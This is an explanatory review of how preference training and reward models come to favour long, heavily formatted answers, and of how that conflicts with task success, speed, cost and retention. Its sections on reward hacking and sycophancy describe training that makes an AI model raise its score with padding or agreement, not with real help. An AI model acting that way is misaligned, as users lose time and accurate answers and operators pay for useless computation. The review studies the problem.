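# When rewarding long, well-formatted answers conflicts with task success, retention and cost

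## How assistants are scored, and what users and operators want

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on judgments about which of two answers is better, and those judgments can favour long, heavily formatted answers that serve the user no better than short ones. If someone asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice, a short reply might say that it is, if the rice cools quickly and goes into the freezer within a day, and that it should be reheated only once, until steaming hot. Another reply might give the same advice in 600 words, with headings on the benefits of freezing, the choice of container and common mistakes, a list of storage times in bold, and an offer to suggest recipes. A rater who has about a minute to compare them may well score the long one higher because it looks more thorough, but the user would need at least two minutes to read it and would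 get the same advice.

One such verdict matters little, but training turns many thousands of them into a score and adjusts the assistant until its answers score well. If raters even slightly favor the long reply in cases like this one, the assistant can start giving longer replies in general, and all its users then have to wait for and read the extra text.

### From a comparison to a score

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In English, a 600-word reply is roughly 800 tokens, and a two-sentence answer is about 40. The model writes tokens one at a time, and each takes computation, so the long reply takes roughly twenty times as much time and computation to generate as the short one.

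A model trained only to continue text from the internet does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the later training into three kinds: training on example answers, on preferences between answers, and on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics. Builders rely mostly on preferences where no program can check the answer. Nobody has a formula for a good answer about rice, for example, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer far more easily than they could write a good one.

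Typically, the rater sees a question and two answers and marks on a scale which answer is better. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Builders commonly keep only which answer won, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The winning answer may itself be wrong, only less so than the other. Raters also work under instructions and time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and they may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. Some raters are paid workers, and others are ordinary users who see two replies side by side in a product. Increasingly, other AI models do the rating from written instructions.

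People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training, so builders train a second model to predict their verdicts. This reward model is usually a language model with a modified final layer, which takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number. The standard way to connect the numbers with the verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a positive strength and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and each strength is the exponential of its score, this becomes the logistic function of the score difference:

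P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these predictions, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same question.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave the actual winner. If it gave the winner 88%, the loss is about 0.13. If it gave the winner 12%, the loss is about 2.1, and training changes the model much more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the result is a proxy,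 not an absolute measure. Many different scoring rules are consistent with the same comparisons, especially for answers unlike those the raters saw.

The data record that the long answer about rice beat the short one, but not whether the rater valued the storage times or just liked the headings. Any feature that helps predict the winner can therefore raise the score, even if it has little to do with the quality of the advice. Length bias is a scorer's preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies, and researchers have since measured it in reward models. Format bias is the same kind of preference for lists, headings, bold text, emoji or links.

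### How training raises the score

The assistant under training is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. In each round of training, the policy answers a large set of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Left to run freely, this process can end in repetitive or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Builders therefore usually add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy then maximizes

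average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where β sets the price of moving away. To compute the KL term, one takes the answers that the policy writes and averages the logarithm of the ratio between their probability under the policy and their probability under the starting model. Take an answer that the policy has become ten times as likely to write. Its logarithm is about 2.3. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used a β of 0.04 in their standard training runs, and at that price the answer incurs a charge of about 0.09 points. At 0.12, the value in their stricter variant, the charge is about 0.28.

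The KL penalty applies to any change in the policy, including a shift toward terser answers, so it doesn't specifically discourage length. It can slow a drift toward long answers, but if the reward model gives enough extra points for headings and added paragraphs, they will outweigh the penalty.

Some builders use other methods. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In another method, the policy writes several answers to each question, and the builder trains it further on those that the reward model scores highest. These methods differ in cost and stability, but a preference for longer answers in the original judgments can reach the assistant through any of them.

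### The proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on when this goes wrong, gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. Six proxies matter most for assistants. Each is plausibly linked to good answers but can also rise for other reasons.

| Proxy | Why it may track a good answer | What else can raise it |
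|---|---|---|
| Length | More text can hold more of what the user needs | Repetition, background, caveats |
| Formatting | Headings and lists help a reader find things | Structure on text too short to need it |
| Rater preference | A person has looked at both answers | A confident tone, an impression of thoroughness |
| Reward-model score | It predicts rater preference quickly and cheaply | Any feature that went along with winning |
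| Thumbs-up | It comes from the person who asked | Flattery, or agreement with what the user already believed |
| Number of messages | People use a helpful tool more | A poor answer that forces the user to ask again |

Neth separates proxies that leave out part of what matters from proxies that measure something else that correlates with what matters. Length is the second kind, since hardly anyone wants more tokens for their own sake. Rater preference is closer to the first kind, because the rater judges the text and usually never learns what happened when someone followed it. The reward-model score is a proxy for rater preference, so it is one step further from what matters.

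Thumbs-up and message counts come from real use, which is a considerable advantage over ratings by people who never had the problem. But a thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked, and most answers receive no reaction. Message counts are part of engagement, meaning how much people use a product within a period. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* includes growth in daily messages among its signs that individual use of ChatGPT expands over time. That is reasonable, particularly if people also bring new kinds of tasks, but message counts also rise when a user who asked about rice has to send a second message to get a short, clear answer.

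Builders have good reason to rely on proxies, which are available immediately. Whether an answer worked may only become clear days later and outside the product, for example when code runs on real data or a landlord replies to a letter.

### The outcomes

Operators, the companies that run assistants, share some goals with their users and also have their own. Four outcomes cover most of what the two groups want.

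Task success means either that the answer is correct or that the user achieves their goal. These can differ, because a user may fail after missing the line they needed in a correct answer, or succeed despite a small error.

Latency is the time between sending a request and receiving either the first token or the whole answer. Most assistants display text as they produce it, so a long answer delays the last line but not necessarily the first. That delay may matter little to a reader who needs only the first line, but it matters a great deal to a program that must wait for the complete answer. Lambert notes that users want answers sooner, yet can take a very fast reply from a reasoning model as a sign that the model is less intelligent.

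The operator initially pays for the computation. Developers who build on a model usually pay by the token, and the cost affects subscribers indirectly through prices and usage limits. Reading the answers also takes time, but that time isn't billed.

Retention is the share of users still active after a set interval, such as a month. Operators value it in itself because a subscription business depends on people staying, but it is only a proxy for how well a tool serves its users. People return to a tool that helps them, but also out of habit, because their past conversations are there, or because their employer has bought it. Someone whose problem is solved for good may have no reason to come back.

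OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) includes both views of retention. The company prefers to judge success by whether a user leaves "having done what you came for", rather than by time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful enough to come back to. Return visits plausibly indicate usefulness, but they become weaker evidence of it if the operator starts changing the product to increase them.

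### Goodhart's law

That last worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by measures of the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. In a first-person account reposted on a blog, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of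 British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), supplied the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Strathern's version of the law is stronger than the evidence usually supports. A measure may stay useful for a while under pressure, or lose only part of its value. The law is best read as a warning against assuming that a measure that tracked quality before it was rewarded will keep doing so afterward. Suppose that, among answers people wrote without any thought of a score, the longer ones tended to be better because writers who knew more wrote more. That correlation does not guarantee that training an assistant to write more will improve its answers. Machine-learning researchers use the term reward hacking for raising the reward in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. This can happen without any intention on the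 model's part, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score.

### Visible answers and hidden reasoning

A current assistant's output can be long in its reasoning, its visible answer, or both. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a separate stream of tokens that products commonly hide or show only in summary. Both the reasoning and the answer take computation and time, but a rater comparing two responses ordinarily sees only the answers.

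A reply that looks shorter to a rater can use more tokens in total. One model might write 2,000 tokens of reasoning about the rice and then a 40-token reply, while another might skip the reasoning and write 800 tokens with headings. The first reply looks terse to the rater, but it took more than twice as many tokens, and the user had to wait through the reasoning before any of the answer appeared. A length bias among raters therefore applies to the visible answer, while the bill and the response time also include the reasoning. Lambert adds that systems typically discard the reasoning between turns to save on serving costs. The visible answer usually stays in the conversation, so the model processes it again with each later message.

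### When length helps

Long answers can still be good. Singhal and colleagues criticize how reward models treat length, but allow that length may be a legitimate goal because longer answers may be more informative. Lambert goes further and objects to the view that preference training only changes style, since how an answer presents information affects what a reader learns.

In one of Lambert's examples, an early model is asked how to sleep better and recommends, in one sentence, a regular bedtime, no caffeine before bed, and a quiet, dark bedroom. A later model replies with headings, a numbered list for tonight and bullet points for every day. Much of the difference is presentation, but the later answer also adds advice to get up if you are still awake, go out into the morning light, and see a clinician if the trouble persists. Someone who has slept badly for weeks may need that advice, while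 someone who wants one thing to try this evening can find it in the first sentence of the short answer. The point where additional text stops helping depends on the question and the reader, so finding it requires some measure of what the reader went on to understand or do, as well as a word count.

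## Theory: why two measures of a good answer can separate

Two measures can each correlate with answer quality and still conflict. For example, useful answers tend to do well both on how thorough they look to a rater and on how quickly a user can read and act on them. But an extra paragraph usually makes an answer look more thorough and take longer to use, so among equally useful answers, those that do better on one measure tend to do worse on the other.

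### Correlation between proxies

Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If proxy A correlates with quality at a, and proxy B at b, the correlation between A and B must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The proof in *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, splits each proxy into a part that follows quality and a leftover part unrelated to it. The parts that follow quality contribute ab to the correlation between the proxies. The leftovers raise that figure if they move together and lower it if they move in opposite directions, by at most the square-root term.

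If both proxies correlate with quality at 0.6, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.28 to 1. Two proxies are guaranteed to correlate positively with each other only when a² + b² exceeds 1, where a and b are their positive correlations with quality. For two equally good proxies, this means each must correlate with quality at more than about 0.71. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, derive ranges of this kind for relationships between variables that different studies have investigated.

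Such reversals occur in real data. Good Morning America recounts an example from New York Yankees batting records that Langford, Schwertman and Owens published in 2001. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs, yet triples and home runs correlated negatively.

If all we know about three quantities is that two of their correlations are a and b, the best guess for the third is ab, which is 0.36 when a and b are both 0.6 and 0.09 when both are 0.3. For assistants, we also know that longer answers seem more thorough but are slower to use. The parts of the two measures that the shared quantity doesn't explain are therefore probably negatively correlated, which makes the third correlation likely to be below ab. The bound also applies to chains of proxies, so length may correlate with raters' preferences, and raters'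 preferences with retention, without length correlating with retention.

### How optimization moves averages

Correlations describe existing answers, but training changes which answers the assistant writes. In the ideal solution to the KL-penalized objective described earlier, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one.

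Suppose the starting model gives a short answer 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time, and the long one scores 0.4 points higher. If β is 0.4, the odds of the long answer rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and it appears 40% of the time. If β is 0.2, the factor is about 7.4 and the share is 65%. Only the ratio of the score difference to β matters here, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. To judge the strength of optimization, one therefore needs to know both β and how widely the reward model spreads its scores.

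Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to study why training can make assistants agree more with users' false beliefs. Their theorem covers any bounded property of an answer, so one can apply it to length, up to some maximum. If g is the property and r is the score, then

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β),

where Cov is the covariance, which equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and both the covariance and the average refer to the starting model's answers. When optimization is weak, this is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. Averages thus move in proportion to how strongly each property already goes along with the score.

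The simple version is exact at every β when the quantities follow a joint normal distribution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) works through this case and shows that the averages shift while the spreads stay the same. A property can shift even if the reward doesn't directly depend on it. For example, if the reward depends only on length, and the number of headings correlates with length at 0.5, then training that lengthens answers by two standard deviations also raises the number of headings by one standard deviation.

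Reweighting usually changes a property little if the starting model's answers barely vary in it. A model that almost never uses emoji will still rarely use them, unless the score strongly favors them. Long answers can also become more common even if they score lower on average than short ones. Suppose short answers always score 0.5, while long ones score 0 nine times in ten and 2 one time in ten, for an average of 0.2. Long answers then become rarer when β is 2 but more common when β is 0.5, because the lower β gives much more weight to the few that score 2. Shapira and colleagues prove a parallel result for best-of-N selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

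### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the starting model's answers average 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 200. Let L be the number of standard deviations an answer's length is above that average, so a 600-token answer has an L of 1. The reward is 0.4L, so longer answers always receive a higher reward. The answer's value for the user's task is 0.3L − 0.15L², which rises up to 600 tokens and then falls.

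Since L has a variance of 1, its covariance with the reward is 0.4. Dividing this covariance by β gives the shift in average length. If that shift is m standard deviations, expected task value changes by 0.3m − 0.15m². The last column assumes the assistant writes 50 tokens a second.

| β | Mean length | Change in reward | Change in task value | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 tokens | 0 | 0 | 8 seconds |
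| 0.4 | 600 tokens | +0.4 | +0.15 | 12 seconds |
| 0.2 | 800 tokens | +0.8 | 0 | 16 seconds |
| 0.133 | 1,000 tokens | +1.2 | −0.45 | 20 seconds |

A builder who tracked only the reward would see steady progress. At 800 tokens, the user does no better on the task than before training, but the answer takes twice as long and costs about twice as much to generate. At 1,000 tokens, the user is clearly worse off. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues found curves with roughly this shape when they optimized against learned reward models.

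In this example, length and task value correlate at 0.82 among the starting model's answers, so anyone who checked the proxy before training would have found it excellent. The covariance approximation would also have predicted that task value rises by 0.9 at the smallest β, but it actually falls by 0.45. The approximation fails because the relationship between task value and length is curved, so task value and reward are not jointly normal. The starting covariance shows whether the first small step raises or lowers task value, and here it raises it.

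The fall in task value after 600 tokens is an assumption. If task value leveled off instead, further training would waste time and money without making the answers any less useful for the task. If it kept rising, the reward model's bias toward length would be harmless or even helpful.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms by which optimization breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. The example above is what they call extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes a system out of the range where people observed the relationship. Most of the starting answers have between 200 and 600 tokens, and a straight line describes task value fairly well over that range but not beyond it. Conditions can also change abruptly at a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too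 low once the wind exceeds the instrument's tolerance. Similarly, an answer might lose many of its readers once it no longer fits on a phone screen. Builders can look for either problem by collecting judgments on answers that are as long as the trained assistant's.

Regressional Goodhart can occur even when the relationship between score and quality has no bend or threshold. If a score is the sum of quality and unrelated noise, picking the highest score selects for both. When quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better in quality. A rater's preference for long answers acts as this kind of noise if it is unrelated to quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four forms, since the chosen answer is still better than average, though by a smaller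 margin than its score.

In causal Goodhart, raising the measure breaks its connection with the goal. If longer human-written answers were better because their writers knew more, training that only adds words makes answers longer without adding the knowledge that made the human answers better. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes the grades instead of teaching. Collecting more human-written answers won't expose the problem, because that requires an experiment that changes length while keeping the information the same.

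Adversarial Goodhart, unlike the other three mechanisms, requires someone with other aims who exploits the measure. In a familiar story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a company knows that its customers choose models by popular vote and that voters like long answers, it has a reason to lengthen its model's answers whether or not this helps anyone.

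### What the reward leaves out

The reward usually omits waiting time and cost, because neither appears in the question or the answer. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that maximizes a proxy depending on only some of the attributes a person values, when limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute that the proxy counts, and raise the proxy further.

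The paper's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. A balanced system has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no amount can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

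For an assistant, the omitted attributes include speed and low cost, and each additional token makes an answer slower and more expensive. If the worked example subtracts 0.1 for the user's and operator's time and money with every additional standard deviation of length, the best average length drops from 600 tokens to about 533. Training to 800 tokens then produces a loss of 0.2 instead of breaking even, but the reward model's scores stay the same.

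The harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a loss only if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, and Neth objects that this may not be possible in practice. In Neth's example, a world contains amounts x and y of two good things, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. A machine that maximizes only x reduces y to zero, leaving a total of about 4.25. This is a loss if the world began with 3 of each (a total of 6), but a small gain if it began with 2 of each (a total of 4).

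Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which compares the starting point with every feasible state in which some omitted attribute is at its minimum. If the starting point is better than all of them, fully optimizing the proxy must eventually make things worse. For assistants, the condition holds if users would prefer today's answers to the most impressive answers the system could produce at its slowest permitted speed, as many probably would. But the result is about the long run and doesn't establish how soon the decline begins, and builders normally limit both the distance from the starting model and the maximum length of an answer.

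*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in the pay of human workers. When an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others, a large bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. A fixed wage can therefore be the better contract, even if the employer has good objective measures of output and the worker responds strongly to incentives. By analogy, a builder whose reward model measures apparent thoroughness well but does not measure waiting time at all may do better to optimize weakly. The analogy is imperfect because a model has no limited supply of effort to divide between tasks. The scarce resources are the reader's time and the operator's computing capacity.

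### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if raising its average value can never lower the true average value. A builder could safely optimize such a proxy as far as they like. The paper's introductory example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

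This robot chooses its rooms without any randomness, but a language model picks its answers partly by chance, which makes the requirement much harder to meet. Suppose that a short, a medium and a long answer have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and that a proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks all three correctly. A policy that gives the short and the long answer half the time each has a higher average true value than one that always gives the medium answer, 1.5 against 1. But the medium policy has the higher average proxy score, 2 against 1.5.

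Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true value does or gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The same holds when considering only policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal, or only policies with little randomness.

The situation is better for a builder who only has to choose among a few finished models. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies has an informative proxy that treats some policies as equal although their true values differ, but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof relied on but did not state: the policies must not all be blends of the same two behaviors. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but gives no reason to think that length,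 a vote or any particular reward model is one.

The definition is also strict, because a proxy is hackable if it misorders even one pair of policies, including a pair that training would never come near. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and wrote in 2022 that builders had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, under which reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. In the worked example, the assistant that writes 1,000 tokens is reward hacking by this standard if task value is the true reward. The one that writes 800 is reward hacking only if the true reward also accounts for the longer wait.

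### How a better proxy can come with lower retention

Operators often cannot wait months to learn how a change affects retention, so they use a measure available sooner. Medical researchers do the same and call the early measure a surrogate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. People with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced the arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively correlated with the true outcome but makes the outcome itself worse.

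*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the danger. One can ask the same questions about an assistant whose answers have become longer.

The change might do harm that the surrogate doesn't capture. For example, longer answers could earn more thumbs-up while the wait drives some users away. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, on cancer trials, explains that a surrogate can still be informative if a treatment's side effects are independent of its benefits, but may stop being useful if the two grow in proportion. Longer answers are close to the proportional case, because the extra text that impresses readers also makes them wait.

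A surrogate and an outcome can move together because something else affects both. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) gives the example of streaming services, where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An analyst who ignores this will overestimate how much an increase in viewing improves retention, even if the change that increased viewing affects retention in no other way.

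A change may move the surrogate for some people and the outcome for others. In an illustrative case, half of an assistant's users are enthusiasts who send 50 messages a week, and 95% of them stay for another month. The other half are occasional users who send 5, and 60% of them stay. A new version with longer answers gives the enthusiasts more to discuss, so they send 55 messages and stay at the same rate. The occasional users find it tiresome, so they send 4 and 56% of them stay. Average messages rise from 27.5 to 29.5 a week while retention falls from 77.5% to 75.5%, although people who send more messages are still more likely to stay.

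The standard safeguard is a condition called surrogacy. Once we know a user's surrogate result and background characteristics, knowing which version the user received must add no information about the outcome (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*). Message counts fail this test in the example because an occasional user who sends 4 messages on the new version may be more annoyed than one who sends 4 on the old version.

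Imperfect surrogates can still support good decisions. Netflix's *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) uses experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a product. Short-term and long-term effects often differ substantially, but the paper found that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, being able to run more tests outweighed the greater reliability of waiting for long-term results. The Netflix models predicted each outcome from earlier values of the same outcome, which is a much closer stand-in than using messages or thumbs-up to predict whether people stay.

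### What theory cannot settle

The theory explains how the two measures can separate, but whether they do depends on covariances that the theory doesn't provide. The sign is almost certain for waiting time and cost, because more visible text takes longer and costs more when the model and the amount of hidden reasoning are held fixed. For task success, the sign can be positive or negative, depending on what people ask.

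The covariances can also change during training. A study of 400-token answers gives little information about what happens at 1,000 tokens, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot certify that a correction for length has worked. Researchers therefore have to measure how strongly reward models favor length and check how well users do with the answers the trained assistant writes.

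## Experiments on reward models and the assistants trained on them

Researchers can measure these covariances by giving a reward model pairs of answers with the same content but different length or formatting, and comparing the scores. They can also train an assistant on the reward model and compare its answers before and after. Scoring pairs takes little compute and isolates one feature at a time, but it doesn't measure how much training would change an assistant's answers. Training an assistant measures this directly, although the results depend on the starting model, the questions and whoever judges the final answers.

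### Length in early reward models

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. For WebGPT, people judged 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that nobody judged. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, but for one it was told, for example, to be unhelpful, and that reply counts as the loser.

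The researchers then generated eight answers to each question and correlated length with score within each group. The average correlation was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Differences between questions can't explain these correlations, because all the answers in a group respond to the same question. Quality could still partly explain them, if the longer answers in a group tended to contain more of what the question asked for.

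The comparison data favored length much less strongly. A rule that always picks the longer answer would have chosen the recorded winner in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The trained reward models chose the winner in 61.5%, 70% and 80% of pairs, respectively, so the WebGPT model beat the length rule by only about six percentage points.

To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues examined how the reward model's scores changed during training. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close throughout. Where there was a large gap, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when the shorter one was preferred. The researchers suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer is preferred, disproportionately affects what the reward model learns.

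Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that raters are usually instructed to choose the more informative answer, which is usually longer. Even raters who follow their instructions carefully can therefore produce data in which length predicts which answer they prefer.

### Bold text, lists, links and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested formatting in *From Lists to Emojis* by collecting answers that contained a given feature, such as bold text, and removing only that feature. This gave them 200 pairs of identically worded answers per feature. A scorer that ignores the feature should favor each version about half the time.

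Zhang and colleagues tested seven scorers, and six of them favored bold text, in 77.5% to 99% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, a general-purpose model used as a judge, favored every feature they tried: bold text in 89.5% of pairs, links in 87%, emoji in 87% and lists in 76%. The scorers' preference for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues trace several of these differences to the training data. For instance, one reward model favored bold text, lists and links but not emoji or exclamation marks, which matched the makeup of the comparisons it was trained on. In the human votes they examined, people also favored bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, but they did not favor emoji or links.

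A figure above 50% may be justified. A list of six freezer storage times is easier to use than the same times in a paragraph, and a good scorer should reflect that. To tell a bias from a reasonable preference, we need to know which answer readers prefer in the same pairs.

### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made that comparison for five features. They asked GPT-4o to lengthen an answer without changing anything else, and then to shorten the result. They paired the lengthened text with the shortened one, so any habits of the rewriting model should appear in both. They did the same for list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

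The reward models scored the padded answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of human judges preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The gap nearly disappeared for structure, because human judges also usually preferred the structured answer. The reward models scored it higher in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in fewer than one pair in six.

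The reward models preferred the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which is slightly less than half but more often than people did. Training an assistant on them would therefore do little to encourage or discourage technical language.

The human figures are also rough, since with 100 pairs the 33.7% has a margin of error of about nine points, though that still puts it well below half. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges chose the same version in only about one in six of the length pairs with a clear majority. Readers preferred the shorter version on average, but many individual readers did not.

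Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train these reward models. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices across the five features, and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Small imbalances in the data had apparently become much stronger preferences in the reward models, much as happened with length in the 2023 experiments.

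### Recent reward models that penalize verbosity

Reward model developers have known about length bias for years, and some have curated their training data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the bias remains. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, because a solution can be made much longer and still be correct. For each problem they prepared a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

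| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It does no better than chance when the two solutions have similar lengths, and it scores well only when the correct one is much longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. They recognize correct solutions fairly well, but an extra 300 words of explanation make a correct solution more likely to lose to a wrong one. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the extra words remove most of its advantage over chance.

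Recent reward models don't necessarily favor short answers in general. On RewardBench 2, which covers a much wider range of requests, the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B correlate with length at +0.27, compared with +0.61 for DeBERTa. Perhaps the longer answers in that collection are better, or the model penalizes padding in math but rewards detail elsewhere. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation among 64 answers to the same question, which is closer to what matters in training. Its absolute value averaged 0.10 across the five models on open-ended requests and 0.08 on math problems. These values are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of 2023, though the two studies used different questions and different models to write the answers.

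Other surface features still have large effects, so a builder who has dealt with length can't assume that other style biases are gone. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points.

### When the vote goes against the longer answer

Arena-StyleConflict, a test from September 2026, uses natural answers instead of rewritten ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, built it from votes in Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. They kept votes on English, single-turn questions without code where the user chose the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. They then sampled 1,000 pairs of answers from these votes.

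Five publicly available reward models agreed with the vote in 20% to 51% of the pairs, averaging 33%. Four of the five did clearly worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A scorer that always picked the longer answer would get 0%.

Some of that shortfall comes from how the test selects its pairs. Suppose that 60% of voters would choose the longer of two answers. Votes from the other 40% can still enter the test, and a reward model that correctly predicts the majority's choice gets every one of them wrong. Even an unbiased reward model could therefore score below 50%. The test also contains no pairs in which the longer answer won, so it can't be used to estimate how common these conflicts are.

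RM-Bench-Hard, another benchmark in the same paper, doesn't depend on single votes. It consists of pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. The same five reward models chose the better answer 52.5% of the time on average. They chose it 85% of the time on safety questions, but only 41% on math, 32% on code and 26% on chat. Together with the results from *One Bias After Another*, this suggests that the direction of the bias now depends on the reward model and the kind of question, so a builder has to measure it for the model in use.

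### Proxy and true scores during training

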